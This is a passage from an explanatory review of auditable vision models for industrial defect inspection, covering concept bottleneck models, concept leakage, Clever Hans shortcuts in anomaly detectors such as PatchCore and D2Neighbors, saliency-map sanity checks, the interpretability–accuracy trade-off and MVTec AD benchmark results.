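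More recent work tries to measure the gap between network and human similarity. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports that its prototypes look more like the test images than those of competing methods. The comparison uses two automatic measures that roughly follow human judgment, because collecting human judgments at that scale wasn't feasible. As with DreamSim, someone would have to check these measures against inspectors' judgments. The expert's 36 examples give the engine-part prototypes a better starting point than purely learned ones, but the study didn't test whether inspectors agree with the network's matches.

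### From image to concepts to verdict

A concept bottleneck model explains its verdict with words instead of pictures. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues describe it as two functions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns the image x into a list ĉ of scores, one for each named concept, and f calculates the verdict ŷ from those scores alone. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "crack", 0.2 for "pore" and 0.8 for "part edge", and f has weights of 4, 2 and 0 and a constant of −2. The result is 3.6 + 0.4 − 2 = 2, so the model flags the part. If an inspector sees that the supposed crack is a harmless scratch and sets the "crack" score to 0, the result falls to −1.6 and the part passes. Prototype networks and evidence maps don't allow this kind of correction. However, one mistaken correction can release a cracked part, so a factory would have to record every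 change.

Engineers can train f on the true concept labels, on the scores that g produces, or jointly with g. Koh and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The second was naming bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training method | Typical error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
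|---|---|---|
| f trained on true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| f trained on predicted scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on the knee task, where radiologists already use those ten concepts to decide the grade. One of the bottleneck models also needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck raised the error by at least 2.4 points. Inspection is more like the knee task if a written standard defines a reject in terms of pores, cracks and their sizes.

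Correcting two concepts reduced the typical knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The team simulated these corrections with the recorded labels, so the result doesn't include mistakes a person might make when correcting the scores. In one model, trained with too little emphasis on the concepts, correcting the scores made the grades slightly worse, because its scores didn't quite measure the concepts they were named after.

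When the team also tried to recover the concepts from an ordinary network after training, the typical concept error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 in the bottleneck models. If engineers know which concepts matter, training the network on them works better than searching for them afterwards. However, people have to label every concept in the training images, which takes far more work than marking each image as sound or flawed.

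### Concepts for factory images

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues applied the method to industrial inspection, to their knowledge for the first time, in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). No inspection dataset had concept labels, so they generated them with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The model described a sample of the images, extracted up to five properties from each description and merged them into a list of fewer than fifty concepts. The list for hazelnuts includes "hole", "visible ink" and "uneven tone". The model then marked each concept as present or absent in every image. On 400 images that people had also labelled, it was right 91.3% of the time.

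Because concepts don't show where an anomaly is, the team added a second branch that produces a heatmap. This branch is trained to reproduce the concept network's features on defect-free images, so a large difference between their features at one position suggests an anomaly there. The system uses the higher of the two branches' results. The table gives the image-level ROC-AUC on MVTec AD.

| Flawed images used in training | Concept branch | Heatmap branch | Combined |
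|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flaws only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Artificial flaws plus one real example of each type | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Real flaws from the collection | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When trained on enough real flaws, the concept branch detected flaws about as well as the heatmap did. When trained only on artificial flaws, it did much worse and pulled the combined score below the heatmap's alone. PatchCore, which needs no flawed images for training, scored 0.99 with its usual large network and 0.86 with the small network that the concept model used. Named concepts are therefore practical mainly for factories that have already collected real examples of their flaws.

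The concept branch determined the result for about 88% to 91% of images. For the rest, the concepts don't explain the verdict. Even when the concept branch determined the result, the heatmap beside the list of concepts shows what another branch flagged as unusual, not the evidence for those concepts.

In a study with 32 participants and 582 responses, the explanations helped people judge the verdict correctly in 73.5% of cases and misled them in 3.1%. For Anomaly-OV, a vision-language model that describes flaws in free text, the figures were 60.7% and 11.7%. These results are encouraging, but the comparison also depends on how often each model was wrong, because an explanation that supports a correct verdict can hardly mislead anyone.

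Stropeni and colleagues also report that correcting most of the concepts made detection nearly perfect in most product categories, but worse for transistors and toothbrushes. The corrections may have helped more than an inspector's would, because the labelling model was told the type of defect, so the "correct" concepts may carry information about the verdict that an inspector wouldn't have. Correcting most of the concepts would also mean doing most of the inspection by hand.

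Machine-made concept names also need checking. *AnyBottle* (2026), another method that names its concepts automatically, recommends human review before anyone bases consequential decisions on them, particularly in safety-critical work. It also warns that a plausible explanation can create unwarranted trust, whether or not it is accurate.

### Information hidden in a concept score

A concept's score can contain information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model gives "pore" a score of 0.95 when the pore makes a casting unacceptable and 0.70 when it doesn't. An inspector reads both scores as "pore present", but the model's final step can use the difference to decide the verdict. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by storing the name of a basketball team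 in its score for "young".

Good accuracy doesn't rule this out, even for the concepts themselves. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace concept scores back to the image and found that the scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.70, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains even with binary values. For example, a model could mark "pore" as present whenever it detects a tool mark that is common on rejected castings.

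An auditor can test for leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the verdict, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the verdict better than the true labels do, they must contain information beyond those labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* bases its leakage measure on this difference. A low value doesn't show that the verdict depends on the concepts, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with almost no leakage avoided it by predicting the verdict from the image instead of from the concepts.

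Some recent remedies give people more control over the concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), an expert deletes concepts that shouldn't influence the verdict, and the model is then retrained without them. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) gives each concept a prototype and checks whether the prototype's best-matching position lies inside the region people marked for that concept. On photographs of birds, animals and cars, it did for most prototypes. This partly answers the complaint that concepts have no meaningful location in the image, although the receptive field at that position may extend beyond the marked region.

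*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful, because lists of concepts are rarely complete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will make avoidable mistakes. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information fills the gaps in the list and stays separate from the part of the score that a person corrects. To encourage this, it adds a training term that penalises wrong verdicts when all the concepts are set to their true values.

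He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A strict model that used only these concepts named the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts almost as well as the strict model, and also responded well to corrections. For each species, an average of about 4.3 of its five largest weights matched those of the strict model, nearly the same agreement as between two strict models trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 matched.

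This is good evidence that leakage needn't make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that an auditor can understand the verdict. The 26-point gain came from numbers that nobody had named, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial. He regards the concern that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts as legitimate but not specific to concept models, and he leaves it aside.

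The case for benign leakage is also weaker when a written standard lists every ground for rejection, because a verdict that depends on unnamed information then has no basis in the standard. If flaws outside the list are possible, a factory could keep the strict concept model and add a separate anomaly detector. The detector would send unfamiliar parts to an inspector, and the record would show which system had flagged the part.

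## Do built-in constraints stop a model from being right for the wrong reasons?

An anomaly detector can catch flaws that a list of concepts leaves out, but it can also flag a flawed part for reasons that have little to do with the flaw. Such an answer counts as correct in testing, but the detector may fail once the images change. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that gives right answers on test data but isn't the flaw itself. Relying on shortcuts is also known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its answers from people's gestures. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists background textures and scanner properties among the shortcuts researchers have found, and both are present in a factory.

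Architectural priors exclude some shortcuts. If a unit's receptive field is 33 pixels wide, a printed label in the corner of the image can't change the unit's response to a pore in the middle. But the label can still add its own evidence to the total for the image, and the unit can still rely on the wrong property of the pixels it receives.

### New resizing software, more missed flaws

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested industrial detectors for this problem in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in March 2025.

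The team chose five MVTec AD categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood) because a very simple detector, D2Neighbors, achieved an F1 of about 0.9 or more on each. D2Neighbors stores the flawless training images and bases a new image's anomaly score on its squared pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest ones, without using any learned features.

To see what the score consisted of, the team split it by pixel and by frequency, which is how fine a pattern is. For a new image x and a stored image u,

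‖x − u‖² = Σ (xᵢ − uᵢ)² = Σ (vₖ · (x − u))²

where each vₖ is a fixed wave pattern, from very coarse to very fine. The first sum splits the distance among pixels and the second among frequencies. Suppose an image has only two pixels, which differ from the stored ones by 3 and 1. By pixel, the contributions are 9 and 1. By frequency, the change common to both pixels contributes (3 + 1)²/2 = 8, and the contrast between them contributes (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. Both splits add up to 10.

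The pixel maps looked reassuring because most of the score came from the flaw. A smaller part came from elsewhere in the image, and the frequency split showed that this part came mainly from the finest patterns, including specks on the pills, wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles, none of which are normally flaws.

The team then changed only the resizing method. They had trained the detectors on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and drops the rest. This subsampling without blurring causes aliasing before the image reaches the detector. The new method smoothed images while shrinking them, which removed much of the fine noise. The table gives the average F1 score with and without a blurring layer that the team added later.

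| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | With blur, old resizing | With blur, new resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The standard D2Neighbors missed 4% of flawed parts before the change and 26% after it, even though the change made the images cleaner. A factory could make the same change in a routine software update.

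PatchCore, which compares local features and takes the largest distance, also got worse. About three quarters of the drop came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Its average over the other four categories fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing made the thin bent bristles of defective toothbrushes too faint for PatchCore's pretrained features to detect.

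On wood, where fine grain covers the whole image, PatchCore fell only from 0.98 to 0.96, while the standard D2Neighbors fell from 0.93 to 0.67. Taking the maximum over local patches probably helped, because slight noise across the whole image doesn't add up in a maximum, but the two detectors differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### How slight noise can outweigh a flaw

A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, which D2Neighbors scales to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a flaw changes 500 of them by 0.5, and noise makes every number differ from the stored image by 0.03. The flaw adds 500 × 0.25 = 125 to the squared distance, and the noise adds about 135. A sound part scores 135 and a flawed one 260, so a threshold of 200 separates them. If the new resizing removes the noise from the new image but not from the stored ones, roughly half of the noise term remains, about 68, so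 the flawed part scores 193, which is below the threshold, and passes.

With absolute differences, the flaw would contribute 250 and the noise about 4,500. With fourth powers, the flaw would contribute 31 and the noise about 0.1. The measured losses were also largest with absolute differences and smallest with fourth powers. But even the fourth-power version lost 0.08, so real images are more complicated than this example.

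One objection is that the sound part's score in the example also fell, from 135 to 68, so lowering the threshold to 130 would separate the parts again. F1 at a fixed threshold can't distinguish a badly placed threshold from a real loss of ability to detect flaws. ROC-AUC could, but the team doesn't report it. Noise that raises every score is also not quite the same kind of shortcut as a watermark that appears only on defective parts. Still, a factory would reset the threshold only if it noticed the problem. Blurring also raised PatchCore's F1 from 0.92 to 0.97 even with the old resizing, so the fine detail had probably been harming detection already.

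The blurring layer applies an 11 by 11 filter to every image, in training and in use. It almost eliminated the loss from the new resizing. But blurring can weaken very fine cracks, so the result may not hold for parts where such cracks matter.

### The detector or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the cause lay more in the detectors' inductive biases than in the data. An inductive bias is a preference built into a learning method, for example through its architecture (an architectural prior), its training objective or its measure of distance.

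The evidence for this is good. The detectors learned only from flawless parts, so no cue in the training images could be linked to a "flawed" label. Changing the exponent in the distance changed the loss on the same images, and the blurring layer nearly removed the loss without new data. The data still contributed, because the noise was in the images.

This complicates the case for priors as an aid to auditing. The blurring layer is an architectural prior, a fixed filter that limits what the detector can respond to, and it worked because the team had already found out which irrelevant detail to exclude. PatchCore scores local patches and takes the maximum, which prevents slight differences across the image from adding up, but it was still vulnerable to changes in fine detail at the flaw itself. An auditor still has to run experiments to find the wrong reasons that a prior doesn't exclude.

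The same team found that networks with the same architecture can learn different shortcuts. It compared four versions of ResNet-50. One was trained on ImageNet labels, and another, CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions. The other two, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were trained to give similar features to different crops of the same photograph. The team then trained two simple classifiers on each network's features, one to distinguish eight kinds of truck and the other to distinguish sixteen kinds of fish.

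CLIP relied partly on a text logo that appears in photographs of garbage trucks. When the team put a similar logo on every test photograph, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while none of the other models lost more than 0.6 points. In photographs of people holding fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded more to the people than to the fish. On a rebalanced set of photographs with people in them, Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6%, and the network trained with labels fell from 86.2% to 84.2%. The team attributes these differences to the training tasks, because text helps CLIP match a picture with its caption, and a person in the centre of a photograph appears in most of the crops that SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match.

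All four networks had convolution, weight sharing and pooling, so these priors can't explain why one relied on logos and two relied on people. Engineers who use a pretrained network for inspection therefore need to know its architecture and how it was trained.

A medical test in the same study is closer to industrial X-ray inspection. A COVID-19 classifier using features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every image from one hospital source correctly, but in a more varied collection it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images without COVID-19 (40%). The team traced the similarity between pairs of X-rays back to regions of both images and found that it came largely from text annotations. Industrial radiographs often carry identification letters too, so a model could learn a similar shortcut.

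### Correct detections based on the wrong pixels

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion about structure. It compared three detectors on all 15 MVTec AD categories. Kernel density estimation scores an image by its distance from the training images, much like D2Neighbors. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs an image, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. A deep one-class model measures distance in the features of VGG-16, a pretrained convolutional network.

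For each detector, the team made a map of the pixels that contributed to its output and compared it with the true outline of the flaw. The Clever Hans score is the detector's ROC-AUC minus the cosine similarity between the map and the outline. A high score means the detector finds flawed parts but its map hardly matches the flaws. The table shows some of the highest scores. The map agreement is calculated from the other two columns.

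| Detector and category | ROC-AUC | Map agreement | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, wood | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.626 |
| Autoencoder, bottles | 0.950 | 0.259 | 0.691 |
| Deep one-class, toothbrushes | 0.964 | 0.204 | 0.760 |
| Deep one-class, zippers | 0.924 | 0.175 | 0.749 |

In one wood image, the natural stripes contributed far more to the score than the small holes that were the flaw. One bottle had a large contamination at its centre, but most of the autoencoder's error came from fine details near the rim, which were harder to reconstruct. In the zipper example, the deep detector responded mainly to the border between the cloth and the white background, not to the place where the zipper had come open.

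The team attributes the deep detector's weakness partly to pooling and similar steps, which can suppress the changes that make up a flaw. This is the harmful invariance described earlier, and here the detector inherits it from a network trained for another task.

The Clever Hans score is only a rough measure, so the individual examples are more convincing than the scores. Suppose a flaw covers 100 pixels and the map marks only 25 of them, all equally. The cosine similarity is then 25/(10 × 5) = 0.5, so a detector that relies entirely on the flaw would still have a Clever Hans score of 0.5. The maps also come from a post-hoc method, so a poor match could reflect an error in the map rather than in the detector.

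Averaging the standardised scores of the three detectors lowered the Clever Hans score, but it also gave a lower ROC-AUC than the deep detector alone. Kauffmann and colleagues rank the combination first when they consider both measures. An inspection team would have to show that the combination holds up better under new conditions before accepting the lower ROC-AUC.

### Comparing a network with features that engineers chose

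Another way to look for wrong reasons is to compare a network's evidence with features whose meaning is known. In aircraft manufacturing, machines lay narrow strips of carbon fibre on a mould, layer by layer, and someone has to inspect each layer visually, which can take up to half of the production time. In *Cross-evaluation of a parallel operating SVM*, Meister, Wermes and colleagues (2021) classified depth images of such layers with a convolutional network and a support vector machine running side by side. The support vector machine separates classes with a flat boundary in the space of its input features, which engineers had designed.

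The team divided each 128 by 128 pixel image into a grid of 16 cells and measured the directions of the edges and the variation in depth in each cell. It then used a statistical test to select the 10 or 20 measurements that best separated six classes: sound material, wrinkles, twists, foreign bodies, gaps and overlaps. An engineer can relate these measurements to the part. For example, diagonal edges were typical of wrinkles, and strong variation in depth was typical of foreign bodies.

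The team estimated each pixel's relevance to the network using integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. It then averaged the relevance within each of the 16 cells and compared the most relevant cells with those that supplied the selected measurements. It is somewhat reassuring if the network's evidence for a wrinkle lies in a cell where the wrinkle's edges are informative, but the engineer has a reason to investigate if it lies in an empty corner.

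But agreement is only weak evidence that the network uses the right property. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so both classifiers can use the same cell for different reasons. The comparison also covered only one example of each class. All 600 images were synthetic, and a generative network may leave traces that differ between classes. The statistical test would select such a trace as readily as a real property of the flaw, and both classifiers would then agree on the same shortcut. The designed features also help little with gaps and overlaps, because their values for these two classes are almost the same.

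Meister and colleagues also compared the network's early feature maps with the edges in the input image. A match between them is even weaker evidence of what the network has learned, because a convolutional network picks out edges before any training.

### Convincing maps from untrained networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some evidence maps look plausible even when the network's weights are random. Convolution preserves edges even with random weights, and people often expect to see edges highlighted.

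The crack from the earlier examples, with a grey value of 60 in a matrix of 110, shows why. An untrained filter with 0.3, −0.7 and 0.2 in each of its three rows gives 3 × (33 − 77 + 22) = −66 over sound matrix and 3 × (33 − 42 + 22) = 39 when centred on the crack. It gives −96 one pixel to the left and −111 one pixel to the right. After the network replaces negative values with zero, the map is blank except for a clean line along the crack.

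An inspector would probably find this map convincing, although nobody trained the filter to find cracks. Other random filters would mark the crack less neatly, but most would respond differently to the crack than to the uniform matrix. Local connectivity and weight sharing therefore make a map look more sensible whether or not the network has learned to recognise flaws.

*Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* assessed whether explanation maps for defects in castings and metal surfaces were consistent with domain knowledge. This check can expose an absurd map, but a map that merely traces edges could also pass, because defects have edges. Any evaluation that relies on plausibility has the same problem.

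Even an accurate map can give false reassurance. In the toothbrush example, a map could correctly mark the bent bristles without showing that the detection depended on detail that new resizing software would remove.

### Using two maps to find missed flaws

*When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) uses post-hoc maps to estimate whether a network has missed a flaw in a part it passed.

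It combines two kinds of map. Grad-CAM, a relative of the class activation map, gives separate maps for the verdicts "defect" and "sound". FullGrad combines information from all layers and gives almost the same map for both verdicts, marking whatever stands out from the background. The method turns each map into a marked region and computes

ΔIoU = IoU(defect map, FullGrad map) − IoU(sound map, FullGrad map)

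If the network detected a flaw in the part but gave it too little weight, the defect map and the FullGrad map should both mark it, so the first overlap should be large. If the overlaps are 0.5 and 0.1, ΔIoU is 0.4. Any part with a ΔIoU above 0.2 goes to an inspector.

To try to strengthen faint traces of flaws, the team also changed each image in two small steps toward a higher defect score from the network before drawing the maps. The main test used 894 sound and 110 flawed images from KolektorSDD2, a public surface-defect dataset. The table compares these methods with a simple check that flags verdicts with confidence below 0.95.

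| Network and check | Missed flaws caught | Sound parts sent to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, low confidence | 2 of 19 | 13 |
| VGG-16, two maps | 10 of 19 | 64 |
| VGG-16, two maps on altered images | 17 of 19 | 468 |
| VGG-16 with attention, two maps | 10 of 14 | 118 |
| VGG-16 with attention, two maps on altered images | 14 of 14 | 631 |

The paper reports 100% recall for the last row, so no flawed part passed without a flag, but the inspector would have to recheck 645 of the 895 parts (72%) that the network had passed. Rechecking the same number at random would catch about 10 of the 14 missed flaws on average, and all 14 only about 1% of the time. The maps therefore do better than chance, but altering the images added 513 unnecessary rechecks to catch the last four flaws, or about 128 for each. That could be acceptable for an engine part, though not for most products. With only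 110 flawed images, zero misses is also compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 3%.

The comparison with confidence is not entirely fair because, on the plain VGG-16, the confidence check flagged 15 parts and the two maps flagged 74. A stricter confidence limit would have flagged more parts and might have caught more flaws, so the methods should be compared at an equal number of rechecks.

Dong and colleagues found that many of the sound parts wrongly flagged as defective had features resembling real defects. Some of these alarms may just reflect edges, since FullGrad draws on early layers. The method also can't reveal a flaw that the network is invariant to.

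### Checks an auditor can run

As a simple first check, based on the resizing experiment, an auditor can photograph or scan the same parts again with a different exposure, scanner or resizing method, leaving the model and its threshold unchanged. With 50 flawed parts, a rise in misses from 4% to 26% would mean about 13 missed parts instead of 2, which is easy to see. A rise to only 8% would mean 4 missed parts, which could be chance. Recording the model's scores and calculating the ROC-AUC would also show whether a new threshold could restore the model's performance.

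When new scans are impractical, software can alter existing images. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, 2025) tests industrial detectors, including PatchCore, on images altered this way. Synthetic changes are easy to make, but they cover only the variations that someone has thought of.

A second check is to mask the flaw with sound material, as described earlier. The auditor should use the inspector's outline of the flaw, not the model's own map. If the defect score falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, something else in the image is keeping it high. The auditor should also mask an equally large sound area in the same way, because the edit itself may affect the score. A plain grey rectangle would be a poor mask for an anomaly detector, which would probably flag it.

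If most of the flawed training images came from scanner A, an auditor can copy a flaw into an image of a sound part from scanner B to test whether the model detects the flaw or the scanner. A model that depends on traces of scanner A will probably pass the edited image as sound, and may flag sound parts from scanner A.

In the third check, the auditor replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, redraws the maps, and measures how similar they are to the originals. If they are nearly the same, they show the structure of the image and not what the network has learned. For PatchCore, the auditor has to randomise the pretrained network and then rebuild the memory of normal patches, since the old entries would no longer be comparable. A map that changes completely passes, but so would a map from a network that has learned to recognise a scanner or a printed label, so this check can't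 replace masking the flaw.

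## How much accuracy does an auditable design cost?

A network designed to show its evidence could save an auditor some of the time spent masking flaws and redrawing maps. But it may also miss more flaws than an ordinary network, and researchers disagree about whether that loss of accuracy is avoidable.

### Rudin's argument and the interpretability tax

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design rather than black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

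Her evidence is strongest for structured data, such as tables where every column already has a meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. Its most accurate models were simple and used meaningful features.

For images, she accepts that deep learning brings major gains and that interpretability is harder to define. She claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her example is ProtoPNet, the prototype network for bird photographs, which she helped develop.

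Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models often exist. Training data are finite, so many different models may fit them almost equally well. She calls this group the Rashomon set, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain an interpretable model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in the opposite case, where the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one and choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy.

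Which models belong to that set depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the set includes both the plain ResNet-50 and the prototype network for ceramic engine parts, although the prototype network missed more than twice as many flaws. For inspection, one would have to define the set by missed flaws.

The opposing view is common in the field. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, states that more accurate models are generally less explainable, with rules, decision trees and linear models the most explainable and deep networks the most accurate. People sometimes call the loss of accuracy an interpretability tax. More accurate vision networks also tend to have less understandable units, which fits this view, though that correlation was moderate and had many exceptions.

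Auditable designs can also take more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that a method for building very small decision trees took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-building. Rudin accepts longer computing times and extra expert work, arguing that a flawed model would be worse when the stakes are high.

The two sides are often talking about different cases. Rudin's best examples use tabular data, while the survey's are complex tasks such as those involving images. They also disagree about how hard designers have tried to build interpretable models. Rudin thinks the belief in a trade-off has led many researchers not to attempt one, and she suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. "Interpretable" can also mean that contributions add up to the score, that an inspector can name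 each concept, or that a person can follow the whole calculation. A network may meet the first definition with almost no loss of accuracy and still fall far short of the third.

### Why a constraint can help or hurt

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, showed how both sides can be right. They don't define interpretability. They treat the demand for it as a constraint, which leaves the learning method a smaller set of models to choose from. A trained model's error then has two parts:

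error = lowest error any model in the set can reach + extra error from learning with limited data

A constraint can't lower the first part, the approximation error, because every model it permits was already in the larger set. It may lower the second part, the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training images by luck.

Suppose the best possible unrestricted network would be wrong on 1% of parts and the best possible auditable one on 2%. Learning from limited data adds error to both. With a few hundred training images, it might add 5 percentage points to the unrestricted network's error and 2 to the auditable network's, so the auditable network would be more accurate, with 4% errors against 6%. With a million images, it might add only 0.5 and 0.2 points, and the unrestricted network would be more accurate, with 1.5% errors against 2.2%.

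This reasoning assumes that training finds the permitted model with the fewest errors on the training images, but in practice training only approximates this. It also leaves out pretraining. A network that has learned general features from a huge image collection needs to learn less from the factory's images, so its estimation error may be small without any constraint. That would weaken the usual case for strong priors on small datasets.

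### What the individual designs lost

The table compares the designs from earlier sections with similar ordinary models.

| Design | Test | Difference from the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | everyday photographs | −1.1 points of accuracy |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | everyday photographs | −2.5 points against VGG-16, five guesses allowed |
| B-cos networks | everyday photographs | −5.0 to +0.3 points of accuracy |
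| FCDD evidence maps | everyday photographs, one category normal | −1 to −3 points of ROC-AUC |
| ProtoPNet | bird species | −3.5 to +2.9 points of accuracy |
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | bird species | −2.4 points of accuracy |
| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | knee X-rays | typical error lower by 0.02 of a grade |
| Prototype network | engine-part patches | −0.2 points of accuracy, −5.3 points of sensitivity |

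On photographs, auditable designs usually lose a few points of accuracy and sometimes none, which is closer to Rudin's position than to the survey's. But only the last row comes from an inspection, and its gap in sensitivity may be due to chance or to the thresholds. Each row also compares a design with its own ordinary counterpart, while a factory would compare it with the best detector it could get.

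### The detectors to beat

The best scores on MVTec AD are now almost perfect. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports an image-level ROC-AUC of 99.85% with features from DINOv3, the successor to the DINOv2 transformer. INP-Former, a 2025 detector that also uses a pretrained transformer, reached 99.7%. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained it in *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) and got 99.67%. *SubspaceAD* (2026) reports 99.2% for its own method and 99.5% for the competing AnomalyDINO. PatchCore had already reached 99.1% in 2021 with a convolutional network.

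Differences this small mean little. The test set has 1,258 flawed and 467 sound images in 15 categories, or about 84 flawed and 31 sound per category. If one sound part in a category of average size scores higher than every flawed part, 1/31 of that category's flawed-sound pairs are in the wrong order. This lowers the category's ROC-AUC by 3.2 points and the average over all categories by 0.21. The gap between Dinomaly2 and the retrained INP-Former is 0.18, so one unusual image could account for it.

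Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues make the same complaint in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) about scores for outlining flaws, where the leading models are often less than one point apart. They add that randomness in training makes such gaps even harder to interpret. This randomness had little effect on INP-Former's image-level score, at least, which had a standard deviation of only 0.01 points when Liang and Osorio Rivera trained the full model five times. But repeated training doesn't show how much the score depends on which parts happen to be in the test set.

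A detector with a nearly perfect average can also miss many flaws. Liang and Osorio Rivera set one alarm threshold for all of MVTec AD, two standard deviations above the mean score of the sound images. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest flaws scored above it, so the detector would have missed 91. Separate thresholds for each category would probably have caught some of these, because scores aren't directly comparable across products.

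### MVTec AD 2

MVTec AD 2, the harder successor to MVTec AD, has more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products, including transparent vials, shiny cans and overlapping grains of rice. Some flaws are extremely small, and each product is photographed under several kinds of lighting. MVTec, the company that publishes the collection, keeps the correct outlines of the flaws secret for part of the test set and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test.

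INP-Former had an image-level ROC-AUC of 99.67% on the old collection. Even after Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained it on the new products, it reached only 63.4% on the public part of the new collection, where guessing would give 50%.

The detectors that outline flaws best also use large transformers. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) compared pixel-level F1 scores on the secret images, first under the training lighting and then under a mix of familiar and new lighting.

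| Detector | F1, familiar lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD, a fast convolutional detector | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, based on INP-Former, best 2025 challenge entry | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The averages combine very different results for different products. SuperADD scored 88.5% on fabric but 11.6% on cans, and only 0.4% on cans under mixed lighting. It also often failed to detect very thin scratches and missing pieces, such as the missing contents of an empty vial.

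PatchCore, one of the older convolutional detectors that do badly in the table, outscored INP-Former on another measure, AU-PRO. AU-PRO averages the share of each flaw that a map covers over a range of thresholds, counting small and large flaws equally. With at most 5% of sound pixels marked, PatchCore scored 41.9% under familiar lighting and 35.8% under mixed lighting, compared with 34.5% and 28.5% for INP-Former. F1 depends on one threshold, so the choice of threshold may explain much of PatchCore's poor F1. The comparison is imperfect because PatchCore received images of 512 by 512 pixels and INP-Former received images of 392 by 392.

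SuperADD is closely related to PatchCore but takes its features from four layers of a DINOv3 transformer with about 840 million parameters. It sets its threshold from normal images alone, so a factory needs no images of flawed parts. As with PatchCore, an engineer could look up the normal patches behind an alarm. On this evidence, basing a verdict on stored examples doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The features used in the comparison remain opaque, though, and this is where the choice between a small convolutional network and a huge transformer matters most to an auditor.

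### When a constraint raised accuracy

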